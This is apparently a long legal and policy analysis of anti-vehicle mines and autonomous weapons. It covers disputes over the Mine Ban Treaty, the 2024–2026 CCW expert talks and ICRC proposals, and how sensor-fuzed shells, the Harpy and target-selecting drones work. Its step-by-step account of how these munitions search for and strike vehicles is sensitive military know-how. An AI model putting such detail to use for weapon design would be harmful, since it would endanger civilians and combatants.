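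France's general claim is too strong. The laws of war also forbid weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody can direct at a specific military target, whatever their makers intended. Britain's objection is better, but it applies mainly to the word "capable". The ICRC's wording is "easily detonated", and a pedestrian does not easily set off a pressure plate that needs a load of 200 kilograms.

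"Easily" is still vague, and a more exact rule needs numbers, such as those in Zambia's 2003 law implementing the treaty. Under that law, a mine is anti-personnel if a tripwire, a breakwire or a weight of less than 150 kilograms can set it off, or if it has a sensitive fuze or anti-handling device that a person can trigger unintentionally. An inspector can check most of this on a test bench without considering the designer's intent. The later treaty on cluster munitions also uses measurable criteria.

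The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. France said the treaty would be meaningless if states could keep real anti-personnel mines under another name, and Britain agreed. They still disagree about mines that were genuinely intended for vehicles but that people can also set off. The broad interpretation is more convincing for tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods. A designer who knows that people can set off these triggers, and fits one anyway, has designed a mine to be exploded by a person, even if the intended target is a vehicle. The broad interpretation is weaker for anti-handling devices, because the treaty expressly permits some of them and does not specify how sensitive they may be.

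Representative Beyer's bill on autonomous weapons, with its undefined phrase "intentionally lethal", invites the same argument about trucks and their drivers.

### Positions and stockpiles

The ICRC's table of May 2006 lists 22 states that thought the treaty covered mines with sensitive fuzes: Australia, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Croatia, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Kenya, Macedonia, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Switzerland, Yemen and Zambia. The table includes Croatia even though it had only offered to discuss tilt rods. Six states thought that the treaty did not cover these mines or that its members should not discuss them under the treaty for the time being: the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

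Germany changed sides. In the previous year's edition, the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2005), it was still in the second group and doubted that seeking legal interpretations would produce agreement. In November 2005 its foreign office wrote to the ICBL that a mine which a person can accidentally set off, through either its fuze or its anti-handling device, counts as an anti-personnel mine.

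The campaign's own count differs slightly. *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006), from the ICBL's research project, Landmine Monitor, lists 24 states as supporting the broad reading, including Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia, Mozambique and Peru, but not Croatia, Italy or Portugal. It lists only Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom as opponents. In both counts, a clear majority of the governments that had taken a position supported the broad reading, but most of the treaty's roughly 150 members at the time had not taken one.

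The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Landmine Monitor also recorded what some states did with their mines and fuzes between about 2001 and 2006:

| State | View of the treaty | What it kept, destroyed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Covers these mines | Banned tripwires and tilt rods on anti-vehicle mines; in 2004 was destroying a stock of 8,954 tilt-rod mines, except for 100 kept for training and research |
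| Slovenia | Covers these mines | Kept 8,228 TMRP-6 mines, which have both pressure and tilt-rod fuzes |
| Croatia | Willing to discuss tilt rods | Kept TMRP-6 mines with tilt rods |
| Germany | Changed to "covers" by 2006 | Retired and destroyed devices that explode when someone lifts the mine |
| Sweden | Preferred to discuss them in the CCW | Kept tilt-rod mines; ordered troops to remove the tripwires from two other models before taking them out of storage |
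| United Kingdom | Does not cover them | Declared tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods unacceptable as triggers for anti-tank mines |
| France | Does not cover them | Destroyed some fuzes that react to a release of pressure or tension |
| Czech Republic | Does not cover them | Kept tilt-rod fuzes for mines it called obsolete and planned to retire within 15 years |
| Hungary | Not listed | Withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service and had destroyed 40,000 by the end of 2003 |
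| Albania | Not listed | Held breakwire mines and planned to destroy them |

These records don't match the legal positions very well. Slovenia believed that the treaty banned mines whose fuzes made them function as anti-personnel mines, yet it kept thousands that could take a tilt rod. It argued that, under the manual, soldiers attach the rod only in exceptional cases, when they expect tanks. Britain rejected the triggers but denied that the treaty forbade them.

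Military usefulness seems to explain more about which restrictions governments accepted. The experts who met in Geneva saw little point in tripwires on anti-vehicle mines and noted that several armies were replacing tilt rods with fuzes that combined sensors, so armies lost fairly little by giving up those triggers. Many of the same experts thought armies still needed anti-handling devices, and governments made fewer concessions about them.

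Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) named Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as preparing to withdraw from the treaty. All five have since left, and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the membership at 162.

### The protocol that never came

Several governments wanted to deal with anti-vehicle mines in the CCW instead. In December 2000 the United States, which had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, proposed a separate CCW protocol on them. According to Human Rights Watch, the proposal's co-sponsors included six members of the Mine Ban Treaty: Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. The proposal needed consensus and did not get it at the CCW's review conference in December 2001, so states set up a group of experts to continue the work.

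According to DefenceTalk, the United States complained that no treaty dealt adequately with mines that stay active for years and contain too little metal for detectors to find. The talks also covered sensitive fuzes and the marking, monitoring and recording of minefields. UN mine-action agencies told the group in 2004 that clearance teams cannot use dogs where anti-vehicle mines have tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods.

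States could not agree on how much harm anti-vehicle mines did, how much military value particular designs had, or whether the proposed rules would help. The organisation Article 36 reports that the proposals offering civilians the most additional protection all met opposition. At the next CCW review conference, in November 2006, some states endorsed a political declaration on anti-vehicle mines, while others rejected that name and preferred "mines other than anti-personnel mines". When states took up the subject again in the CCW in 2012, there was still no protocol.

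Japan argued in 2003 that the CCW was the better forum because it was already discussing concrete proposals. That was a reasonable view then, but it meant moving the question from a treaty where most of the governments that spoke favoured a broad ban to a body where a few could block any new rule. The ICRC objected at the time that the opinions of states outside the Mine Ban Treaty had no bearing on what its members had already agreed. The CCW later also became the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

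### Casualties, and two kinds of test

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) jointly counted the casualties of anti-vehicle mines for several years. Their *Global Mapping and Analysis of Anti-Vehicle Mine Incidents in 2018* (2019) records 199 incidents in 23 states and territories, which killed 226 people and injured 343. Civilians made up 53 percent of these casualties. This appears to be the most recent worldwide count for anti-vehicle mines alone.

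SIPRI reports 727 anti-vehicle mine incidents and 2,077 casualties from 2015 to 2018. Annual casualties were highest in 2015, at 598, 60 percent of them civilians (GICHD 2016), and lowest in 2016, at 423. GICHD's *487 casualties of anti vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017* notes that in some states anti-vehicle mines threatened civilians more than anti-personnel mines did. The problem was getting worse in some countries, including Mali, where GICHD (2018) described a rapid rise in civilian casualties as the threat moved from the north to the more populated centre.

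MAG reports that landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024. That total combines anti-vehicle mines with anti-personnel mines and leftover shells and bombs, so it doesn't show whether anti-vehicle mines are killing more people than they did in 2018.

In 2003 Britain said that nobody had presented evidence that sensitive fuzes on anti-tank mines caused a significant humanitarian problem. Later counts show that anti-vehicle mines cause hundreds of casualties a year, even allowing for incidents that researchers only suspected were due to these mines, but they do not show how many of the victims set off a mine on foot. Incidents in 2018 averaged 2.9 casualties, which suggests that many of the victims were travelling together in vehicles. If so, a ban on sensitive fuzes would have spared relatively few of them, because the mines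 were reacting to vehicles as their makers intended.

Neither interpretation of the treaty covers a mine that takes 200 kilograms to set off and blows up a crowded minibus. The narrow interpretation excludes it because its makers designed it for vehicles, and the broad one excludes it because a pedestrian could not easily have set it off. The broad interpretation is therefore only partly an effect-based test, although people often describe the dispute as one between a design-based test and an effect-based test. It depends on whether a person could easily set off the mine, regardless of who else the explosion kills.

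Under a full effect-based test, harm to a vehicle's passengers would count. Civilian vehicles use most roads, so the test would forbid an anti-vehicle mine on an ordinary road but might permit it in a fenced field in front of a tank column. The result depends on where the mine is laid. That is a problem for a treaty that also bans making and storing weapons, because an inspector in a warehouse can measure the weight needed to set off a mine but cannot know where it will be used.

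One advantage of asking what can set off a weapon is that engineers can answer the question before anyone uses the weapon. For a truck-hunting drone, they could check whether its software would send it towards a pedestrian or a cyclist. The answer would be less certain than for a mine, because a recognition model may behave differently in fog or over a landscape unlike those in its training data. A drone that reliably ignored pedestrians would also pass this test even though it killed the driver of every truck it hit.

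### Does accepting the mine mean accepting the machine?

Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), written for the renewed CCW talks, argues that governments' reasons for tolerating anti-vehicle mines would also justify machines that attack vehicles without a human deciding on each attack.

A weapon set off by its victims may strike civilians as readily as soldiers. There are only two ways to avoid this. One is to build a trigger that civilians cannot set off. Article 36 considers this extremely hard and perhaps impossible, because weight is a very poor guide to whether a vehicle is military. The other is to keep civilians away from the weapon. Armies can mark and guard a minefield, limit how long the mines stay active, keep records, and make the mines easy to find.

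All of these measures can fail. Fences and guards may not last through a war, and people under enough pressure will ignore warning signs. A timer prevents harm only if civilians stay away while the mine is live. Finding a single mine on ten kilometres of road is much harder than clearing a known minefield.

In the CCW, governments tended to weigh military need against the risk to civilians case by case, rather than insist on keeping civilians out completely. Article 36 objects that this makes the weapon's inability to tell soldiers from civilians secondary to a judgement about proportionality. By the same reasoning, an army could send out machines "striking military and civilian vehicles at random" if it judged the expected harm of the whole deployment proportionate. Nobody would need to be "in the loop" after launch, although some states said at the time that they required a person in the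 loop for decisions to attack.

The charge of inconsistency has some merit. Someone who lays an anti-vehicle mine chooses the place and the kind of target but never sees the vehicle that will set it off. A government that keeps these mines therefore cannot consistently hold that a person must approve every attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons avoids the problem by excluding mines, but it does not explain why they should be treated differently.

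Article 36 goes too far in suggesting that accepting the mines leads to attacks at random. An attack must meet the requirement of proportionality as well as that of distinction. An officer who mines a mountain pass an hour before enemy tanks are due, on a road that civilians have abandoned, has good reason to expect that tanks will set off the mines. A government that accepts this use of mines must also accept a vehicle-hunting drone in similar conditions, with a small area, a short period and almost no civilians, but it need not accept a drone that searches a busy motorway.

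The CCW talks are also weak evidence of what governments accept in principle. Many governments wanted stricter rules, but the CCW works by consensus, so objections from a few members can leave a weapon unregulated.

An argument from consistency can also support the opposite conclusion. Article 36 expects readers to find the vehicle-hunting machine alarming and so to think worse of the mine. A defence ministry could reply that armies have lawfully used anti-vehicle mines for decades, so a weapon cannot be unacceptable merely because no human decides on each attack. Which of them is right depends on how closely mines and drones resemble each other, and they differ in at least three important ways.

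Mines do not move, so once people know where a minefield is, they can fence it, map it, drive around it and eventually clear it. A drone can carry the danger to people who had no reason to expect it, like the three who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone is worse in this respect, and most of the measures Article 36 lists for keeping civilians away from mines would be useless against it.

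Mines also last much longer than small attack drones, which run out of power within hours. A mine without a timer can remain dangerous long after the war. Someone launching a drone can make a fair guess about the traffic on a road that afternoon, but nobody can predict the traffic over the next ten years, by which time the tanks may have gone and school buses may be using the road. Timers can shorten the danger. The experts in 2001 reported a strong trend towards limiting the lives of scattered anti-vehicle mines to four to six days, though some doubted that the mechanisms would be as reliable as manufacturers predicted.

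The difference in lifespan may matter less than the image of a forgotten minefield suggests. GICHD's *423 casualties of anti vehicle mines incidents reported in 2016* (2017) found that almost nine out of ten casualties that year occurred in conflict settings. Some of those mines may have been old, but many were probably recently laid, and a short-lived weapon that could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones might have hit the same people.

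Finally, soldiers cannot disarm an ordinary mine remotely. If a convoy of refugees turns onto the road, they would have to go back and lift the mine by hand. An operator can call off a drone that still has a radio link, which is a strong reason for treating a supervised drone more leniently than a mine. If jamming cuts the link and the drone keeps searching for targets, the operator can no longer call it off, and for the rest of its flight it is close to what Article 36 feared, a mine that searches for vehicles.

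## The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It wanted to ban weapons that target people, and weapons too unpredictable for their users to foresee the effects. Autonomous weapons that attack objects would stay legal, within four kinds of limit:

- The type of target, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature.
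- The place, duration and scale of use, so that a person can judge in advance what the weapon might hit.
- The situation, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Governments have been discussing such rules in Geneva under the CCW, a framework treaty under which they never agreed on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents of a future agreement. They spent much of their debate on the word "lethal" and whether it excludes weapons that attack objects.

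### Why people and objects get different rules

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turns part of the 2021 position into treaty language. The proposed ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

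The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law, because the weapon would have to spare wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might get hold of these weapons, and that police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

These arguments barely apply to a gun that shoots at missiles, since a missile can't surrender. The ICRC therefore accepts autonomous attacks on objects, but it wants to limit them to objects that are military objectives by nature.

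Under the law, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Objects that qualify by nature have an inherently military character, and the ICRC lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank qualifies whether it is fighting, parked in a depot or being moved by rail. The other three grounds depend on circumstances, which can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that an army borrows and then returns to civilian use.

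Trucks are harder to classify than tanks. A truck built for an army is probably military by nature, while a commercial truck that the army has hired to carry shells is a military objective only because of its use. Under the ICRC's rule, a drone like the Hornet could attack purpose-built army vehicles by itself but not hired ones, even when both carry the same ammunition.

The rule deals with objects whose legal status changes, but it does not prevent misidentification. The ICRC relies on its other limits, and on the ban on unpredictable weapons, to reduce that risk. That ban applies to any target, so it could cover a truck-hunting drone with an unreliable recognition model.

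The rule also has little to do with whether anyone is inside the target. It allows an autonomous attack on a crewed tank, but it could bar an autonomous gun from shooting down small drones. Soldiers often arm drones sold for photography, and a strict lawyer might argue that such a drone is a military objective only by use. It is more sensible to treat the drone as a munition once it is fitted with explosives, but a treaty would need to make this explicit.

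### When does an attack on a vehicle target a person?

An obvious objection to the ICRC's ban is that "targeting people" has no clear meaning when people are inside the target.

The ICRC's wording answers the question fairly well, because it depends on what triggers the weapon. If a drone would attack the same tank with nobody inside, its target profile represents a tank and the ban does not apply. Engineers can check this on a test range with an empty vehicle. The answer would be equally clear for most aircraft, ships and trucks.

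A few cases would remain difficult. A motorcycle's rider makes up much of the shape and heat that a sensor detects, so a drone trained on pictures of ridden motorcycles is partly detecting a person. A designer might also program a truck-hunting drone to check for a warm body in the cab, to avoid wasting the drone on wrecks. That profile would represent a person even though the target was the truck. The ICRC's draft covers how people use a weapon as well as how they design it, so it might also apply if a commander sent a drone after a particular car because a general was in it. Negotiators could settle most of these cases with a sentence or two of explanation.

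Putting the line there at all is harder to defend. The ICRC worries that an autonomous weapon would kill soldiers who are surrendering, and tank crews surrender too. If a crew stops and climbs out with raised hands, a drone that looks only for tanks will not detect the surrender, and the explosion may kill them beside the vehicle. This must be rarer than the same mistake against infantry, and a supervisor with a working video link could prevent it. But the difference is only one of degree, and it disappears if the drone has lost its link.

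The Holy See proposed a ban that would reach further. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the talks on 31 August, the Holy See's delegate wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". The second criterion depends on a weapon's expected effects and is stricter than the ordinary rule of proportionality, which tolerates some civilian deaths. It would forbid an autonomous interceptor over a city if its users expected debris to kill even one civilian, although the incoming missile might kill hundreds. But it would permit a drone that attacked tanks in an empty desert, because the crews are not civilians.

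### The dispute over "lethal"

The experts' mandate was to discuss "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but governments had never agreed on what "lethal" meant. In January 2026 the group's chair, a Dutch ambassador, presented a revised draft that left out an earlier definition of the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks. That draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can identify, select and engage "a target" without an operator's intervention. It added that such a weapon would still fit the description if it were used only "to damage or destroy objects" or to injure people, so the draft covered weapons that target radars as well as those that target soldiers.

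When the experts met for their last session on 31 August, six governments wanted to put lethality into the main description:

| Government | What it proposed |
|---|---|
| Russia | Add "causing death to a person" |
| China | Describe the weapons as designed to kill people and capable of doing so |
| United States | Add "with lethal force" |
| India | Add "with lethal force", and preferably "designed to" |
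| Israel | Add "with lethal force", and replace "can" with "designed to" |
| South Korea | Add either "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person", and keep the sentence about objects |

Russia's delegate argued that without such words the description would cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which was outside the group's mandate. This is a reasonable point about procedure, because governments had agreed to discuss lethal weapons, and "lethal" adds nothing if it also describes a machine that can only disable an unoccupied radar.

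France, Switzerland, Austria and Norway opposed the change. France's delegate said that international humanitarian law has no definition of lethality. Austria considered the word "lethal" unnecessary even in the name of the weapons, though it was willing to accept it there. Ireland and Panama also objected in the afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript. Panama pointed out that the law protects civilian objects, and protects civilians from injury as well as death, so a rule about killing alone would be narrower than the law it was meant to support. New Zealand was cautious because it thought the addition might narrow the description too much.

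Norway made the most detailed case. Its delegate argued that "lethal" describes what a weapon can do. If the description required a death, nobody could tell whether it covered a weapon until someone had fired it. Norway also opposed "designed to", because designers' intentions are hard to prove and most weapons are made to produce a physical effect that people can use for different purposes. It argued that limiting the description to weapons designed to kill would leave only anti-personnel weapons.

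Norway's argument about waiting for a death is a good answer to Russia's wording but not to the American phrase, since a weapon can be capable of lethal force before anyone fires it. Norway's argument about design is stronger. Under China's proposal, the maker of a truck-hunting drone could truthfully report that it had designed the drone to destroy trucks. The drone would then fall outside the talks even if every strike killed a driver.

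### What the experts adopted

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, quotes its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the report, such a system consists of at least one weapon and the technology that operates together with it. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

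The governments that wanted lethality in the main description got a reference to death, and their opponents got the word "capable". Shortly before the adoption, the chair put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that "capable" applies to everything after it, including the loss of life, and that the weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when someone uses it only against objects.

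No delegation challenged this explanation at the sitting, but like Australia's statement during the mine negotiations, it isn't part of the text. A government that wanted a narrower rule could still argue that "results in loss of life" requires a death.

On the chair's interpretation, the description covers a truck-hunting drone that can choose its own target, because the drone can kill the driver. It also covers the Phalanx, which can fire on crewed aircraft and boats. It would leave out a jammer that can only make a drone land harmlessly. Whether it covers the interceptor in orbit depends on whether possible deaths from debris count. "Lethal" therefore excludes very few weapons that use explosives or bullets.

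Sari thinks the description may also be broader in what it counts as part of a weapon. An earlier draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the adopted description requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, software elsewhere may process the data, and a distant launcher may fire. Sari argues that equipment could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack, and might then need a legal review. An AI model on a remote server that chose which radar tracks to attack could be part of the weapon system, even if its developer had never supplied a weapon.

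### Choosing a tank and choosing "tanks"

The dispute over which systems the draft excluded may matter more for counter-materiel weapons than the one over "lethal". The draft left out any system if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined its specific target or a "specific group of targets". Brazil's delegate understood this as a way to avoid covering fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after an operator aims them at a chosen target.

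The ICRC feared that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A person could then tell a weapon to destroy any tank it found, and governments could claim that a human had chosen the target. Pakistan's delegate called a munition sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and a long period, "the paradigm case" of what the talks were about. Pakistan argued that if the exception included such munitions, the description would cover very little.

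The chair's recorded explanation supports the ICRC and Pakistan. Under that explanation, a particular formation that personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a category from which the weapon chooses its own target does not. The description therefore covers a drone that someone sends along a road to look for trucks, but not one that an operator launches at a convoy a scout has just filmed. The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction, and both are hard to apply if the convoy scatters before the drone arrives.

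Brazil wanted to narrow the exception by requiring people to choose "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well. A loitering munition might circle for hours or days in search of a target, and by then the convoy might be parked beside a school. Switzerland, Ireland and Panama supported Brazil's proposal, and Norway and New Zealand found it promising. The chair's explanation dealt only with who chose the targets and included no time limit.

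### Existing air defences

Some governments did not want new rules to cover weapons that their armed forces already use. China's delegate said the talks should exclude technologies that "have existed for long" and conventional weapons that international law already regulates. Norway's delegate said some governments wanted to leave out existing weapons that had caused little controversy, and gave the example of close-in weapon systems, which include the Phalanx.

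Norway saw no problem with including them. Like France, Pakistan and Chile, it stressed that the description does not forbid anything by itself, and it thought close-in guns raised no particular concerns about human control. The December draft had left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Italy wanted to leave any such exclusions to later negotiations.

Age is a poor reason to exclude a weapon from a treaty. If a navy gives a forty-year-old gun software that learns from examples, the gun may make errors that its operators have never seen. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that existing autonomous weapons have been limited in their types of target, duration, area and environment. Those limits better explain why the guns have caused little controversy, and they closely resemble what the ICRC wants to require. A treaty could cover the Phalanx and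 let ships keep using it within such limits.

Governments with air defences still have some reason to worry, because a broad description makes every later rule apply to more weapons. A rule that a human must approve each shot would make the Phalanx useless against a fast missile. Türkiye wanted the text to state that human control does not mean constant direct control, and was concerned about systems that must defend themselves when the enemy disrupts communications. A clear statement that supervision can be enough for a defensive gun would address these concerns better than leaving the gun out of the description.

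### The missing ban on targeting people

Campaigners were willing to accept a description that covered weapons aimed at both people and objects, because they wanted a separate ban on those aimed at people. Stop Killer Robots told the August session that the draft did "not address the crucial issue of anti-personnel autonomous weapon systems". Sri Lanka asked for an "explicit unconditional ban" on weapons designed to target humans directly, to prevent "digital dehumanization". Like the ICRC, it wanted the description to stay neutral about targets.

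The draft governments received in July omitted both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature. The December version had included a recommendation to restrict the weapons to "military objects", a looser phrase that could include a hired truck. The ICRC asked the experts to add both rules but urged governments to start negotiating on the existing text even without them.

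Instead, the text became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes this partly to pressure from Russia and the United States. The final report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer refers to ethical considerations or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential. Their removal also matters for weapons aimed at objects, since an unreliable interceptor can kill people even if its target profile covers only objects.

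The campaign for a separate ban has continued. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### The November decision

By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of the 128 members that Ziegler counts in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a majority alone could not start negotiations at the November review conference.

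Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes that week in detail from a standpoint sympathetic to a treaty. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States and Russia objected to much of the wording. On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November both had been removed from the text.

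The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". As Løvold points out, the consensus requirement lets Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules in the CCW. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, ban weapons that target people, limit attacks on objects to military objectives by nature, or exempt existing air defences. Even the September description is provisional. Removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" does not prevent governments from agreeing on either, but it gives those that want neither an argument for leaving them out.

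Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. A smaller group of governments could adopt the ICRC's ban on targeting people without Russian or American consent. They could also agree more easily on limits for weapons that attack vehicles. But those rules would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

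## Munitions that search for vehicles and radars

Weapons that select which vehicle to attack are older than the Geneva talks. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, have been in service since the early 2000s, and the Israeli Harpy munition, which searches for radars, has been in service longer. In Ukraine, cheap drones are starting to search for and attack trucks. When governments outlawed most cluster munitions in 2008, they wrote an exclusion for the two shells. The general laws of war therefore set most of the limits on these weapons. The most important rule here is proportionality, which protects civilians but not the soldiers inside a target.

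### Shells that look for tanks

Both shells fit an ordinary 155-millimetre howitzer and carry two submunitions, smaller weapons that the shell releases in flight. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, and presentations by the makers describe much the same sequence:

1. Gunners fire the shell towards an area where they expect armoured vehicles. BONUS can reach 35 kilometres.
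2. Above the area, the shell ejects its submunitions. Those of SMArt hang from parachutes. Those of BONUS have small wings and fall at 45 metres a second, spinning 15 times a second.
3. Between 150 and 175 metres above the ground, each submunition starts to scan in a tightening spiral. One from SMArt covers up to 35,000 square metres, according to Diehl (2007), one of its makers. One from BONUS covers 32,000, a circle about 200 metres across, in less than four seconds.
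4. A processor compares the readings with a target profile. SMArt measures heat and uses both active and passive radar. BONUS measures heat and, in its second version, also scans shapes with a laser, so that it can reject anything too high, too low or too wide.
5. At the first match the warhead fires. The explosion folds a metal dish into a slug that travels at over two kilometres a second and goes through the thin armour on the vehicle's roof.
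6. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself. If that fails, its battery runs out.

The gunners choose about three hectares of ground for each submunition, whose electronics then select a vehicle in that area. Nobody can check the selection or call the weapon off after it is fired. According to Wikipedia's *Bofors 155 Bonus*, the slug goes through the hull and kills or wounds the crew.

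Most claims about accuracy come from the manufacturers. BAE Systems' brochure *155mm BONUS* (2017) promises at least one hit per shell and sensors that separate "combat-worthy targets from false targets". KNDS's *155mm Bonus* calls the hit rate "combat proven" by the French Army but gives no figures.

The most useful numbers also come from the manufacturer's side. Gerhardsson (2002), in *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions*, presented a test of 25 submunitions that came down with targets inside their search areas. Nineteen detected a target, and 16 of those hit it. Three gave false alarms, which means they fired at something else, because the weapon fires immediately on detection. The other three destroyed themselves on reaching the ground. The 16 hits came from 14 shells, so the brochure's claim is about right when a target is certain to be underneath. The results were less favorable in Gerhardsson's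 simulations of desert combat, where an even chance of destroying 30 percent of a group of vehicles took between 6 and 12 shells.

Combat figures are rarer. American gunners in Iraq in 2003 fired 108 rounds of SADARM, a similar US shell, and counted 48 destroyed vehicles. Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that neither SMArt nor BONUS had seen combat, which is hard to reconcile with KNDS's claim. Both have since reached Ukraine. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* covers the use of SMArt there, and *Bofors 155 Bonus* reports that photographs of a BONUS submunition appeared in January 2023. It is unclear how many wrong targets they attacked there.

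About one submunition in eight gave a false alarm in the BONUS test. That version lacked the laser that checks shapes, so newer ones may do better. The test used tanks as targets, so it doesn't show how often the weapon would mistake a lorry for a tank. Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and Article 36 complained in 2012 that nobody had made clear whether a civilian vehicle's heat could set off SMArt or BONUS. Armies also have a financial reason to avoid wasting these shells on civilian vehicles. A 2002 Pentagon memo estimated that a BONUS shell cost $25,000 to $35,000 and a SMArt shell up to $60,000.

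### A munition that waits for a radar

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead. Its operators program it with a search area and the signals of the radars it should attack, then launch it from a canister. It flies to the area and circles, for hours if necessary, while a receiver scans for radar transmissions. When a signal matches one in its memory, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes. If it finds nothing, it eventually destroys itself.

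Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Harpy-class munitions among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger each time. This capability is well established, but there is little public evidence on how often these munitions attack the wrong transmitter.

A radar signal is a much better guide to military status than weight or heat. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, and such a radar is a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's proposed rule would allow an autonomous attack on it. But the signal doesn't show what is near the radar. Air-defence radars usually have operators in a cabin or vehicle close by, and an army may park a radar beside a block of flats. The original Harpy has no camera that could show the operators or the flats. The enemy could also put a decoy transmitter in a village.

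The length of the Harpy's search matters more for the law than the type of target it attacks. A BONUS shell arrives within a couple of minutes of firing, so the gunners' information is still fairly recent. By the time a Harpy finds a radar, the people who launched it may be relying on information that is hours old.

### Drones that find their own trucks

Software in Russian and Ukrainian drones does two jobs that news reports often confuse. The more common one is "last mile" steering, or lock-on, in which the software follows a truck that a pilot has marked on the video feed, even if jamming cuts the link. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (Бабич, 2026) cites an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment who says that Ukrainian drones increasingly finish their attacks this way. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, neither army had used machine vision on a large scale for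 anything but lock-on.

The other job is choosing the target. Someone loads a route and an area before launch. Without satellite signals, the drone can find its way by matching its camera view with stored terrain images, as American Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s. Over the area, a recognition model sorts what the camera shows into categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". The drone then dives at something in the category it was sent to attack.

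Finding a computer in a drone's wreckage doesn't establish who chose the target, because the same computer can run software that selects a target or software that only steers the final approach to one a person selected. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July carried Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes the same module in another Russian strike drone, the V2U, where it steers the final approach. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because the drone had no antenna and investigators could read its code.

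Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the armed forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. The earlier trial near Bakhmut, in which drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers, is still unconfirmed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and reports that the drones had a "Terminator mode". Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes them as set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, they were not counter-materiel weapons, because they were set to attack people as well as equipment.

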